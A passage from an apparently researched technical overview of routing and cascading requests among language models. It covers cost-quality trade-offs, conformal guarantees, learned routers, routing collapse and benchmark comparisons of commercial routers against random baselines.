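In one of their examples, two models cost 0.5 and 1, and their estimated qualities are 0.5 and 0.8. With *λ* = 0.1, the cheap model is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 and the expensive one 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70, so the system calls the expensive model first. If its answer looks bad enough to lower its estimated quality to 0.1, stopping is worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, while calling the cheap model as well is worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. The system therefore calls the cheap model and returns its answer, whereas an ordinary cascade never moves from an expensive model to a cheap one.

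They also proved that a simple threshold is the best way to run a cascade only if costs don't vary between requests, the estimated quality of models not yet called is the same for every request, and the quality of a chain equals that of its last model.

The practical gain depends on how accurate the estimates are. The new methods beat the baselines by up to 14% on SWE-Bench, a collection of real software problems, where the system could check each answer by running the benchmark's own tests. On tasks without a reliable check, where the estimates came from token probabilities, the advantage was at most 1.2%.

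### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An operator may want to promise at most 5% wrong answers, but an ordinary confidence threshold has no fixed relation to an error rate. Dou and colleagues used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from questions with known answers. Let *α* be the error rate allowed for each model. For multiple-choice questions, the procedure is:

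1. Ask each model every question in a labelled calibration set 16 times, and record how often the correct answer appears.
2. Set the model's cut-off at a frequency that the correct answer reaches on at least a share 1 − *α* of these questions.
3. For a new question, sample 16 answers and keep each option that reaches the cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, return it. Otherwise, escalate.

Suppose the weak model picks A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. If the cut-off is half of the samples, only A remains, so the system returns it. If the cut-off is a fifth, both A and B remain, so the question goes to the strong model.

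Each model's list omits the correct answer on at most a fraction *α* of questions. A cascade of *K* models therefore returns a wrong answer from a one-option list on at most a fraction *Kα* of all questions. For two models and a target of 5%, the operator sets *α* to 2.5%. The guarantee doesn't cover cases where even the last model's list has more than one option and the system returns the most frequent answer anyway.

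The guarantee also rests on assumptions that a live product may not meet. The calibration questions and the new ones must be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix in no particular order. The operator needs labelled answers (Dou and colleagues recommend at least 200), and each question must have a finite list of possible answers, which rules out most chatbot conversations for now. Finally, the guarantee holds only on average, so an overall error rate of 5% could mean 2% on nine tenths of the traffic and 32% on the rest.

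With *α* at 10% and a pair of Llama models, the lists missed the correct answer on 13.0% of questions in one medical benchmark and 12.4% in a science benchmark. Both rates are above *α* but below the guaranteed maximum of 20%.

Confident errors don't break the guarantee, but they can eliminate the savings. If the correct answer never appears among the samples on more than a share *α* of the calibration questions, the cut-off falls to zero, so every option passes and the system escalates every question. On two difficult benchmarks, the weak Llama model's lists typically kept every option, and the cascade escalated everything. The operator still pays for the weak model's samples, so the cascade then costs more than the strong model alone. The cost comparison also assumes that an operator without a cascade would sample the strong model 16 times. The 16 weak samples would be much harder to justify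 if the alternative were a single strong call.

Other methods offer different guarantees. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) divides a total error budget among the stages of a cascade, which also lets the operator see where the risk arises. It too assumes exchangeability, and it requires an error measure that has an upper limit and moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Learn-Then-Test tries many candidate thresholds and picks one that keeps the error rate below the target with a stated probability, such as 95%. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it to decide when to stop a single model's reasoning early.

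### Waiting times and speculative decoding

A cascade can be faster on average but slower for users whose requests it escalates. If the weak model takes 2 seconds, the check half a second and the strong model 8 seconds, the average wait at 30% escalation is 4.9 seconds. But users whose requests are escalated wait 10.5 seconds, compared with 8 if the product used only the strong model. Calling both models at once would shorten their wait, but would mean paying for the strong model on every request.

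Cascades also work poorly with streaming, which shows an answer word by word as the model writes it. The system can't check the complete answer until the weak model has finished, so it must either keep the user waiting or show text that it may have to withdraw.

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few tokens and a large model checks them in parallel, which is faster than having the large model write them one at a time. In the standard version, the final text follows the large model's probabilities, so the method saves time without changing quality. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) proposes a version that checks the draft against a mixture of both models' probabilities. The system can then keep some of the small model's wording where the large model gives other words a higher probability, and it chooses between the models for each token rather than once per answer.

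## What learned routers are trained to optimize

Because a router chooses a model using only the request, its designers have to train it to predict which models tend to do well on which requests. What it learns depends on how they grade the answers in its training data and how heavily they weight cost.

### Building a router

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a few thousand requests, ideally similar to those users will send.
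2. Send every request to every model in the roster, and record the answers and their costs.
3. Grade the answers with an answer key, software tests, human raters or a judge model.
4. Train a small predictor to estimate the grades, and often the costs, from the request alone.

*LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates the first three steps for 18 models. Its benchmark has 4,767 questions, so running every model on every question would produce nearly 86,000 answers. The result is a table with a row for each question, a column for each model, and a grade and a price in each cell.

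The predictor's input is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Training the predictor is quick. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) did it in 5 to 11 seconds on one graphics processor once they had the embeddings. Running the models and grading their answers accounts for nearly all the expense. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) stresses that how developers measure success matters as much as how they collect the data.

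### The decision rule and lambda

Let *qᵢ* be the predicted quality of model *i*'s answer to a request and *cᵢ* its predicted cost. The usual rule is to choose the model with the highest

*qᵢ* − *λcᵢ*

The operator sets *λ* (lambda), which converts cost into units of quality. If quality means the chance of a correct answer, 1/*λ* is the most the operator will pay for one additional correct answer. Cascade routing uses the same formula but can revise its estimates after each answer.

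Suppose a customer asks the support assistant how changing her plan mid-month will affect her next bill. The predictions below are invented, and *λ* applies to each cent of cost.

| Model | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Predicted cost | Score at *λ* = 0.02 | Score at *λ* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 0.05 cents | 0.699 | 0.695 |
| Medium | 85% | 0.5 cents | 0.840 | **0.800** |
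| Large | 92% | 2.5 cents | **0.870** | 0.670 |

The large model costs 2 cents more than the medium one and is 7 percentage points more likely to be right, so each additional correct answer costs about 29 cents. At *λ* = 0.02, the operator will pay up to 50 cents for one, so the router sends the request to the large model. At *λ* = 0.10, the operator will pay only up to 10 cents, so the router picks the medium model.

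Agrawal and Gupta (2025), in *LLMRank*, measured the effect of *λ* on 5,193 test questions from RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from 11 models of the GPT-4 generation. (Their values of *λ* are large because they measure cost in dollars per request.)

| System | Average quality | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| LLMRank, *λ* = 0 | 84.3% | $5.78 |
| LLMRank, *λ* = 1,000 | 79.4% | $1.41 |
| LLMRank, *λ* = 100,000 | 74.3% | $0.83 |
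| GPT-4 for every question | 81.2% | $17.24 |
| Mistral 7B for every question | 57.1% | $0.71 |

Even at *λ* = 0, where cost doesn't count, the router cost less than GPT-4 because it sent many questions to cheaper models that it predicted would do at least as well. Agrawal and Gupta built *λ* into the grades used for training, so each value of *λ* needs its own router. If a router predicts quality and cost separately, the operator can change *λ* without retraining it.

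Some systems use a price cap instead of *λ*. They discard every model whose predicted cost is above the cap and choose the remaining model with the highest predicted quality.

### What the grades measure

Benchmark questions with known answers are the easiest to grade, but a single attempt can be right or wrong by luck. In *RouterDC*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) therefore had each model answer open-ended questions several times and used the share of correct answers as its grade. This grade still does not measure tone, clarity or usefulness, and a benchmark's mix of questions may differ greatly from the product's traffic.

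*Hybrid LLM* trained its router on the difference in quality between a small and a large model's answers to the same request. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) reports that this method reduced calls to the large model by up to 40% with no loss of quality. However, the quality scores came from an automatic text-scoring method, and the router's test questions came from the same dataset as its training questions. A small difference can also mean that both answers are bad. The small model is then the sensible choice of the two, but a third model might have answered well.

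Human votes can grade answers to questions that have no answer key. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) started from 80,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts. Each pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of the votes on average, so Ong and colleagues grouped the models into ten tiers by their position on the site's leaderboard, treating the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They also had GPT-4 judge about 120,000 more pairs of answers, for around $700.

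One of their four routers works like a system that recommends films. It learns a list of numbers for each model and combines it with the request's embedding to get a score *δ*. The predicted probability that the strong model wins the vote is

P(strong wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*δ*_strong − *δ*_weak))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The router chooses the strong model if its predicted probability of winning a vote is at least *α*, a threshold the operator sets. If the strong model's score is higher by 1, that probability is 73%, so the request goes to the strong model at *α* = 0.6 and to the weak one at *α* = 0.8. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, judge this design the most cost-effective of the four.

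A vote shows which answer someone preferred, but not by how much, so a 73% chance of a slightly better-worded email counts the same as a 73% chance of avoiding a serious mistake. The threshold *α* doesn't include prices either. If the strong model becomes cheaper, the *λ* rule automatically uses it more, but an operator using *α* has to lower it by hand.

Nearest-neighbour routers need no training. They look up stored requests whose embeddings are closest to the new request's and average each model's grades on them. Lai and colleagues used 50 neighbours. Other routers sort the stored requests into clusters beforehand and use each model's record in the new request's cluster. An operator can add a model by running it on the stored requests. Both methods assume that requests with similar embeddings suit the same models, which can fail when an easy and a hard question concern the same subject.

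Several models often answer a request equally well, which can weaken the training signal. Zooter, a router from 2023, converted grades from a reward model into shares that add up to 1. A reward model predicts how much people would like an answer. The share of model *i* is e^(*sᵢ*) divided by the sum of e^(*s*) over all models, where *s* is a model's grade. If three models score 1 and four score 0, each good model gets 22% and each bad one 8%. A router trained to reproduce these shares gets only a weak signal about which models to avoid.

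RouterDC addresses this with contrastive learning, which moves matching items closer together and mismatched items further apart. It learns an embedding for each model as well as for each request. For every training question, it treats the three highest-scoring models as good matches and low-scoring ones as bad matches. For each good match, it minimizes

−log [ e^sim(request, good) / (e^sim(request, good) + Σ e^sim(request, bad)) ]

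Here "sim" measures how similar two embeddings are, and the sum covers the bad matches. Because the loss compares good models only with bad ones, training doesn't force the router to choose a single winner among the good ones. Training with the first term alone was unstable, so a second term keeps the embeddings of similar questions close together. Chen and colleagues reported gains of 2.76% on the kinds of task used in training and 1.90% on others. Neither term includes price. Leaving it out hardly mattered for their seven models, which all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it would matter a lot for models whose prices differ a hundredfold.

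In *Router-R1* (2025), the router is itself a language model. It alternates between reasoning and calling other models, then combines their responses into one answer. It learns through reinforcement learning, by trying different sequences of calls and receiving a reward that depends on the final answer and the cost. Because the reward comes only at the end, it doesn't show which calls helped. In tests by Feng and colleagues, routers that worked in several rounds did not consistently beat those that chose a model only once. The extra rounds often added cost and redundant information.

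*Hybrid LLM* and Zooter are now mostly of historical interest, and newer papers use RouteLLM mainly for comparison. Routers that choose among many models have largely replaced two-model designs, and some can include a new model without retraining. According to Moslem and Kelleher, ICL-Router (2026) does this by testing the new model on a small set of questions. RouteLMT (2026) still uses the idea behind *Hybrid LLM*, choosing between a small and a large translation model by predicting how much the large one would improve the translation. Feng and colleagues found that the best router varied with the task and the budget, and that simpler designs overtook more complex ones when cost counted more.

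### Routing collapse

A router with a generous budget should still send easy requests to cheap models, but Lai and colleagues found in *When Routing Collapses* (2026) that many routers don't. They tested routers that use a price cap and gradually raised the cap. On RouterBench, several of these routers sent almost every question to GPT-4 once the cap allowed it, which the first version of the paper called routing collapse. An oracle router, which knows in advance how well each model will answer and picks the cheapest of those that will answer best, used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of questions.

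That version gave near-ties as the cause. On 94.9% of RouterBench questions, the best two models do equally well, so a tiny prediction error decides which one the router picks. But random errors should favour the cheaper model as often as the more expensive one. Lai and colleagues tested this in the current version by adding random noise to artificial scores, and the more expensive model won about half the time. When they also gave a small bonus to models that were better on average, the more expensive model won 68% to 79% of the time across four benchmarks. When they assigned the same bonuses to models at random, it again won about half the time.

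Lai and colleagues now attribute the problem to ties combined with a general preference for expensive models. Suppose an expensive model answers 80% of all questions correctly and a cheap one 60%. On an easy question both would be right, but a predictor that stays close to these averages might estimate 95% for the expensive model and 90% for the cheap one. If both are under the price cap, the router ignores their prices and picks the expensive model. Three common types of trained router picked the expensive model in 79% to 98% of such ties. When the researchers removed each model's average score and kept only the part that varied between questions, that share fell to between 46% and 49%.

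Using *λ* instead of a cap would help in the easy case. At *λ* = 0.10 per cent, a 2-cent price difference subtracts 0.20 from the strong model's score, far more than its predicted advantage of 0.05. The same penalty would also stop the router from using the strong model when it really was 15 points better. EquiRouter, the remedy proposed by Lai and colleagues, therefore lets price decide only between models of about equal quality. For each training request, it learns to rank model *i* above model *j* if

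- *i*'s answer is better by more than a small tolerance, or
- the answers are equally good within that tolerance, and *i* is cheaper.

If *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the router's scores for the two models, the loss for such a pair is log(1 + e^−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*)), which approaches zero as *sᵢ* − *sⱼ* increases. When a request arrives, the router picks the highest-ranked model under the cap.

On RouterBench, EquiRouter matched the strongest model's accuracy at 89.1% of the cost of using that model for every query. The best competing router cost 97.5%, so EquiRouter was 8.6% cheaper. On the other three benchmarks, the saving was 11.2%, 1.3% and 10.8%. The first version of the paper reported a saving of about 17% on RouterBench.

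Breaking ties by price contributed little to EquiRouter's result on RouterBench. Without that rule, EquiRouter still needed only 89.3% of the strongest model's cost, so most of its lead must come from other parts of the design. The ranking of routers also changed with the amount of training data. When 60% of the questions were used for training, instead of the main experiment's 40%, EquiRouter needed 91.9%, and two older routers did better, at 88.7% and 90.7%.

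The comparison with the oracle also exaggerates how much a real router could save. Many RouterBench questions are multiple choice, and the oracle can select cheap models that happened to guess right. If ten models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, but no router could predict which.

Routers can also learn to send almost every request to the cheapest model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the correct choice for 79.3% of test requests, and three versions of a router reached that accuracy by choosing it almost every time. On medical exam questions, the router got 39.2% right, although at least one model in the roster could answer about 83%.

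### What the objective leaves out

None of these routers has a separate term for safety. Lai and colleagues recommend checking cost savings against the safety requirements of each application, but EquiRouter's loss contains only quality and price. Correctness grades come from questions that a model is supposed to answer, so a router trained on them doesn't learn which models refuse dangerous requests. Votes could even train the router to send dangerous requests to models that comply, if people who make such requests vote for those models. A developer could subtract a third term, *μrᵢ*, where *rᵢ* is the predicted probability of harmful compliance (answering a request that the developer's policy says the model should refuse) and *μ* is its weight. Without such a term or a separate safeguard, a change in *λ* can change which requests the product refuses.

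Most routers also treat each request separately, so a follow-up question in a long conversation may go to a different model, with a different style and a different reading of what came before. Even a small change in wording can change which model answers. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of how often a router chooses the same model after someone paraphrases a request or adds typing errors. Developers can use such tests to compare finished routers, but the usual training objective doesn't reward consistency.

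Privacy is hard to express as a penalty. A hospital may want patient records to stay on its own computers no matter how good an outside model is, and no value of *λ* guarantees that. Removing forbidden models before the router chooses is simpler. *Harnessing Chain-of-Thought Metadata for Task Routing and Adversarial Prompt Detection* (2025) mentions systems that use privacy to decide whether a request stays on the user's device or goes to the cloud.

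The rule also uses average costs, which hide the risk of an unusually large bill. A model that always costs 1 cent has the same average cost as one that costs half a cent 99% of the time and 50.5 cents otherwise. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) considers a developer with $100 a month to spend on OpenRouter. Service stops when the money runs out, and one very long answer can use up what is left. Answer lengths are hard to predict, so the paper's router learns how likely very expensive answers are and aims to complete as many tasks as possible within the budget.

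Finally, the rule leaves out the cost of the grades. In the earlier price example, a request costs 4.5 cents on Fable 5.1 and 0.045 cents on Haiku 5.5, so running 10,000 training requests on both would cost about $455. A router that sends a fifth of requests to Fable saves about 3.6 cents per request compared with using Fable for everything, so it would recover that cost after roughly 13,000 requests. Paying people 50 cents to grade each of the 20,000 answers would add $10,000 and raise the break-even point to about 293,000 requests. That is few for a popular product but may be too many for an internal tool, especially if its models change every few months.

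One way to reduce this cost is to train the router on ordinary usage records, in which only one model answered each request. Moslem and Kelleher describe a 2025 method by Tsiourvas and colleagues that does this and corrects for the earlier system's non-random assignment of requests to models. *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026), by Lai, Ye and others, is about training routers with sparse grades.

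### Who chooses lambda

The operator normally sets *λ*, and the person asking the question rarely sees it. In the billing example, raising *λ* from 0.02 to 0.10 saves the operator 2 cents and lowers the customer's chance of a correct answer from 92% to 85%. If she pays a fixed subscription, her price stays the same, and she may not notice the drop in accuracy.

Operators can reply that lower costs let them offer free versions, higher usage limits or lower prices, so more people get access. Lai and colleagues make a similar argument for routing in general. Many users would also accept slightly lower quality for a faster answer. How far lower costs justify a high *λ* depends on whether users share in the savings, which an outsider can't tell from the router. Letting users set the balance between quality and cost would ease the conflict. *IPR* (2025) describes a router that allows this, although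 the "user" in such systems may be the developer paying for the calls and not the person typing the question.

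## How routers compare with simple baselines

A router can be evaluated at any value of *λ* by its accuracy (the share of requests it gets right) and its average cost per request. Researchers usually plot accuracy against cost. Each model on its own is a point on this plot, and a router traces a curve as *λ* changes.

The oracle router outperforms every real router because it is right whenever any model in the roster is. A useful router has to beat the random router baseline.

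### Why a coin toss traces a straight line

Suppose a weak model gets 60% of requests right for $2 per thousand, and a strong model gets 90% right for $42. A weighted coin sends a share *p* of requests to the strong model. On average, the results are

- cost per thousand requests: 2 + 40*p* dollars
- accuracy: 60 + 30*p* percent

A random router's cost and accuracy both rise linearly with *p*, the probability that it sends a query to the strong model, so its results lie on the straight line between the two models. At *p* = 0.5, it costs $22 and gets 75% right. A company could truthfully advertise a router that costs $22 and gets 74% right as 48% cheaper than the strong model, but random routing would be more accurate at the same cost and needs no training data.

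A router that escalates a fraction *p* of requests has an accuracy of 60 plus *p* times the average gain, in percentage points, on those requests. Random escalation gains 30 points on average, so at equal cost a router is more accurate only if its escalated requests gain more than 30 points on average.

The line also shows which models are worth including. A third model that costs $22 and gets 70% right is not, because choosing at random between the first two gets 75% right at the same price. Models that no mixture of other models can beat form the cost-accuracy frontier, and a well-designed random router mixes two of them.

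### Benchmark results, 2024 to 2026

*RouterBench* (2024), by Hu, Bieker and colleagues, contains 405,467 recorded answers, each with a quality score and a cost, so researchers can test routers without running any models. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) notes that 57 of RouterBench's 64 tasks come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), by Wang, White and colleagues, reports that none of the learned routers in the original RouterBench study beat a random mix of frontier models. The recorded models are long out of date, but researchers still use the data for comparison.

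For *RouterArena*, Lu and colleagues tested 12 finished routers, three commercial and nine open-source, on 8,400 questions from 44 subject categories. They also ran 42 models on every question, and classed a question as hard if at most four models got it right and easy if at least 20 did. The table shows five of the routers. GPT-5 is included because OpenAI built a router into the product. CARROT predicts each model's quality and cost, and MIRT-BERT is an academic design based on the statistics of exam questions.

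| Router | Cost per 1,000 questions | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $14.02 | 74.0% | 95.1% | 68.6% | 27.5% |
| Azure | $0.54 | 68.1% | 93.3% | 59.5% | 17.9% |
| Not Diamond | $9.34 | 68.0% | 92.5% | 61.9% | 15.1% |
| CARROT | $2.06 | 67.2% | 95.0% | 58.0% | 9.0% |
| MIRT-BERT | $0.15 | 66.9% | 95.9% | 56.8% | 7.1% |

Not Diamond, a commercial router, cost about 62 times as much as MIRT-BERT and was 1.1 percentage points more accurate. *RouterArena* doesn't include a random baseline, but we can calculate one from the table. Choosing randomly between Azure's router and GPT-5, with the odds set to bring the cost to $9.34, would be about 72% accurate, four percentage points higher than Not Diamond.

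These routers chose from different sets of models, so a poor result may be due to the models available rather than the router's choices. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nearly all its routers the same models, with 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters in one test and 13 flagship models in the other.

When choosing among the small models, the four leading routing methods had almost the same accuracy. They did about as well as a rule that sends every question in a dataset to the model with the best overall score on that dataset, which requires little more than telling mathematics questions from coding questions. On 410 questions that at most three of the 20 models could answer, two of the leading routers picked a model that could answer correctly less than a quarter of the time. Among the flagship models, several routers did worse than using GPT-5 for every question.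 OpenRouter's automatic router, which used its own larger pool of models, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5.

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, first ignoring cost. The five best differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points. Zooter, the 2023 design, had the highest average, and a plain nearest-neighbour router was 0.06 points behind. The best configurations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The leading methods also performed similarly when cost was taken into account.

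The leading routers reached similar scores while making different choices. Some pairs of routers picked different models for up to 70% of questions, but each router's extra failures nearly cancelled out its extra successes. Lu and colleagues think the routers mostly learn which models are strong on average. This approach fails when most of the strong models get a question wrong and only one or two other models can answer it. Such questions made up 8.5% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle.

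More training improved routers only slightly. Lu and colleagues increased the training data from about 23,000 to 302,000 questions, used a larger model to represent the questions, and trained it together with the router. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.24 points but remained 13.27 points below the oracle. They suggest giving routers part of a model's answer as well as the question, which would make a router more like a cascade.

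### Grading errors and the oracle

Lu and colleagues ran each model ten times on their own benchmark's questions to measure how much of the gap to the oracle comes from lucky guesses. They counted a model as correct on a question only if most of its attempts were correct. The oracle's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap remained.

Systematic grading errors can have larger effects. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani graded four Gemma 4 models with an AI judge and, where possible, with answer keys. The table shows how much more accurate the largest model was than the smallest.

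| Benchmark | Gain according to the judge | Gain according to the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general exam questions) | 15.9 points | 28.9 points |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 50.7 points | 40.4 points |

On MMLU, the judge often marked down answers with the correct letter, especially those from the larger models. On MedQA, it gave full marks to some fluent medical explanations that ended in the wrong letter. A router trained on the judge's grades would underestimate the benefit of the large model on MMLU and overestimate it on MedQA.

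The test setup also introduced errors. Garg and Sagtani limited answers to 256 tokens on MMLU, which cut off 65% of them, and to 512 on MedQA, which cut off 57%. On MMLU, their software could not find an answer letter in 12.4% of the smallest model's responses and 5.4% of the largest model's. They excluded these responses from the answer-key scores, which are therefore imperfect too.

Garg and Sagtani conclude that published estimates of what routing could gain are substantially inflated. Their figures support a weaker claim, because correcting the grades raised the apparent gain on one benchmark and lowered it on the other. Whether a question counts as "unsolvable" also depends on which models are in the pool. DeepSeek V3, a model from another developer, solved 46.7% of the MMLU questions it tried that no Gemma model had solved.

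### Six commercial routers against a coin toss

Wang and colleagues ran the random-router test on six off-the-shelf routers in 14 settings. They used 800 evaluation queries, divided equally among coding, following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics, question answering, office work, tool use and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. In late August 2026 they sent each query to each router and recorded which model it picked. They then ran that model themselves to measure every router's cost and accuracy in the same way. Their own set of models had 26 entries, some of which were the same model at different levels of thinking effort.

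The random router chose between Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheap Google model, and Claude Opus 5 at high effort, the most accurate of the 26. For each comparison, its odds were set so that its average cost equalled the commercial router's. It was also tested with two slightly older models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, because some commercial routers did not yet offer Gemini 3.7 Flash, which came out on 13 August. The last two columns show each commercial router's accuracy minus the random router's, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

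| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 | Accuracy | Against Flash/Opus | Against Luna/Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter auto, medium | $42.95 | 76.1% | −5.5 ± 2.1 | −3.9 ± 2.2 |
| OpenRouter auto, high | $68.83 | 77.9% | −4.0 ± 2.0 | −2.9 ± 2.3 |
| OpenRouter auto, extra high | $59.04 | 78.5% | −3.3 ± 2.0 | −2.2 ± 2.2 |
| OpenRouter beta, medium | $9.54 | 73.5% | −7.7 ± 2.5 | −4.1 ± 2.5 |
| OpenRouter beta, high | $23.50 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.5 | −6.1 ± 2.3 |
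| OpenRouter beta, extra high | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 ± 1.9 | −1.0 ± 1.8 |
| Azure, balanced | $15.69 | 72.8% | −8.4 ± 2.6 | −5.1 ± 2.5 |
| Azure, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 | −1.3 ± 1.7 |
| Not Diamond, cost | $22.91 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.7 | −6.0 ± 2.5 |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 ± 2.2 | −1.6 ± 2.1 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 | +0.1 ± 2.1 |
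| Nadir, two models | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 | +0.4 ± 2.4 |
| Nadir, three models | $114.83 | 80.6% | −1.8 ± 1.2 | −0.1 ± 2.4 |
| Orca, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 | −8.0 ± 2.6 |

No router setting beat a coin toss between Flash and Opus. Only vLLM's router came within the margin of error, and Wang and colleagues had fitted it to their own training questions. Orca trailed the coin toss by 10.5 points. Wang and colleagues also compared each router with a coin toss between models available to it at the time. In that comparison, five settings were within the margin of error and the other nine did worse.

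Choosing randomly between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 gave 81.2% accuracy at $10 per thousand queries. Nadir's two-model setting gave 81.1% accuracy and cost twelve times as much. Random choice did so well because Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less.

The coin has an advantage, though, because Wang and colleagues could pick its two models after seeing test results for all 26, whereas a company has to choose its models before it knows what its customers will ask. Some of the products are also designed for other goals. OpenRouter's router picks the models that its users choose most often for each kind of task, and vLLM's is designed only for accuracy, with no way to save money. Nadir leaves the choice of models to the customer, and Wang and colleagues set it up with Claude models only.

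### Four patterns in the routers' choices

Wang and colleagues found four patterns in the routers' choices, although no router showed all of them equally. They attribute the first three to the usual practice of scoring routers by total accuracy and total cost.

Wang and colleagues found that routers had at most a weak tendency to send harder queries to more capable models. They defined a query's difficulty as the share of models that failed it, and measured the tendency with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which compares pairs of queries and ignores those tied on difficulty or capability. Gamma is 1 if the harder query always goes to the more capable model, 0 if there is no tendency either way, and −1 if the harder query always goes to the less capable model. The highest value for any setting was 0.18, which means the harder query went to the more capable model in 59% of untied pairs.

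Sending the hardest queries to the strong model would not be the best policy either, as the Rasch model shows. This model comes from exam statistics and describes each test-taker by one ability and each question by one difficulty. If a strong model has ability *a*, a weak one has ability *b* and a query has difficulty *d*, their chances of a correct answer are *s*(*a* − *d*) and *s*(*b* − *d*), where *s*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) is the logistic function. The gain from escalation is therefore

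*s*(*a* − *d*) − *s*(*b* − *d*)

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, the gain changes with difficulty as follows:

| Difficulty *d* | Weak model right | Strong model right | Gain from escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95.3% | 99.3% | 0.04 |
| −1 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.04 |

The gain is largest where the two logistic curves have equal slopes. Because the slope of *s* is the same at *x* and −*x*, this is where *a* − *d* = *d* − *b*, or *d* = (*a* + *b*)/2. The gain approaches zero at both extremes of difficulty. In a test with the cheapest and the most accurate model, escalating queries between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty gave accuracy 6.3 points higher than escalating the hardest fifth.

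Wang and colleagues still want routers to escalate the hardest queries, because they think users would prefer the better model to try even when it will probably fail. They acknowledge that readers may reject this judgement, and an operator who wants the most correct answers for the money has good reason to. A gamma near zero is weak evidence of a fault, because a router that concentrated on moderately hard queries could also score low. But such a router should beat the coin, and none of these routers did.

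Queries with longer answers tended to be harder (gamma of 0.52), yet five settings tended to send queries with shorter answers to more expensive models. This can be the better choice under the *λ* rule. Suppose the strong model is 20 points more likely to be right on each of two queries and charges $20 per million output tokens. If one answer takes 100 tokens and the other 5,000, the same gain costs 0.2 cents on the first and 10 cents on the second. Again using the cheapest and most accurate models, escalating the fifth of queries with the shortest answers was 1.6 points less accurate than escalating the hardest fifth, but cost 1.5% as much.

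Wang and colleagues call this accuracy hacking and propose charging every answer at its model's average cost. However, the operator does save that money. Their objection is stronger where a long answer is worth more to the user than a short one, since a benchmark counts both as one correct answer. The routers' loss to the coin doesn't depend on this argument, because that comparison used the actual cost of each answer and so already favored routers that escalated questions with short answers.

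Many routers sent nearly all of a benchmark's queries to the same model. Wang and colleagues measured this with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 if a query's source reveals nothing about the router's choice and 1 if it fully determines the choice. The values ranged from 0.36 to 0.79, except for Orca, which scored zero because it spread each source's queries over dozens of models. If the mathematics questions used to train a router are mostly difficult, it may learn to send all mathematics to an expensive model, even a request to add two numbers. Such a router can do well on a benchmark that resembles its training data and poorly on a product's real traffic.

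Orca picked 96 different models for the 800 queries, and Azure picked 10 or 13, depending on the setting. Most of these models were below the frontier, so choosing at random between two better models would have given better results for the same money. Wang and colleagues also calculated the best possible result for a router that knows every query's difficulty and sends harder queries to stronger models. With only two models, this router came within one point of the best roster of any size. A larger roster could help if its models were good at different things, but the researchers found little sign of this.

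They then built a router that chose between only two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5. They trained it to estimate a query's difficulty from the internal activity of a separate 27-billion-parameter model as that model processes the query. The router avoided all four patterns but was still no more accurate than the coin. The gap between the two models was so small that choosing well between them could improve little.

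Widening the gap between the two models by replacing Gemini with the much weaker gpt-oss-20b did not help, and the router did worse than a coin flip. Even a router with perfect knowledge of difficulty did worse than the coin flip, by 1.9 to 6.4 points, because it spent money on long answers to queries that Opus 5 often failed too. As in learning to defer, a router needs to know more than which queries are hard.

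### How far the result reaches

The study covers single English queries from benchmarks, which may not resemble what customers ask. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per query, so some grades reflect luck. They sent the routers only the text of each query, without descriptions of any tools the model could use, and they left out routers that coding products such as Cursor use to pick a model at each turn. They work for a company, Fastino Labs, and no independent group has yet repeated the comparison. But their finding agrees with the academic benchmarks, which used other models and routers.

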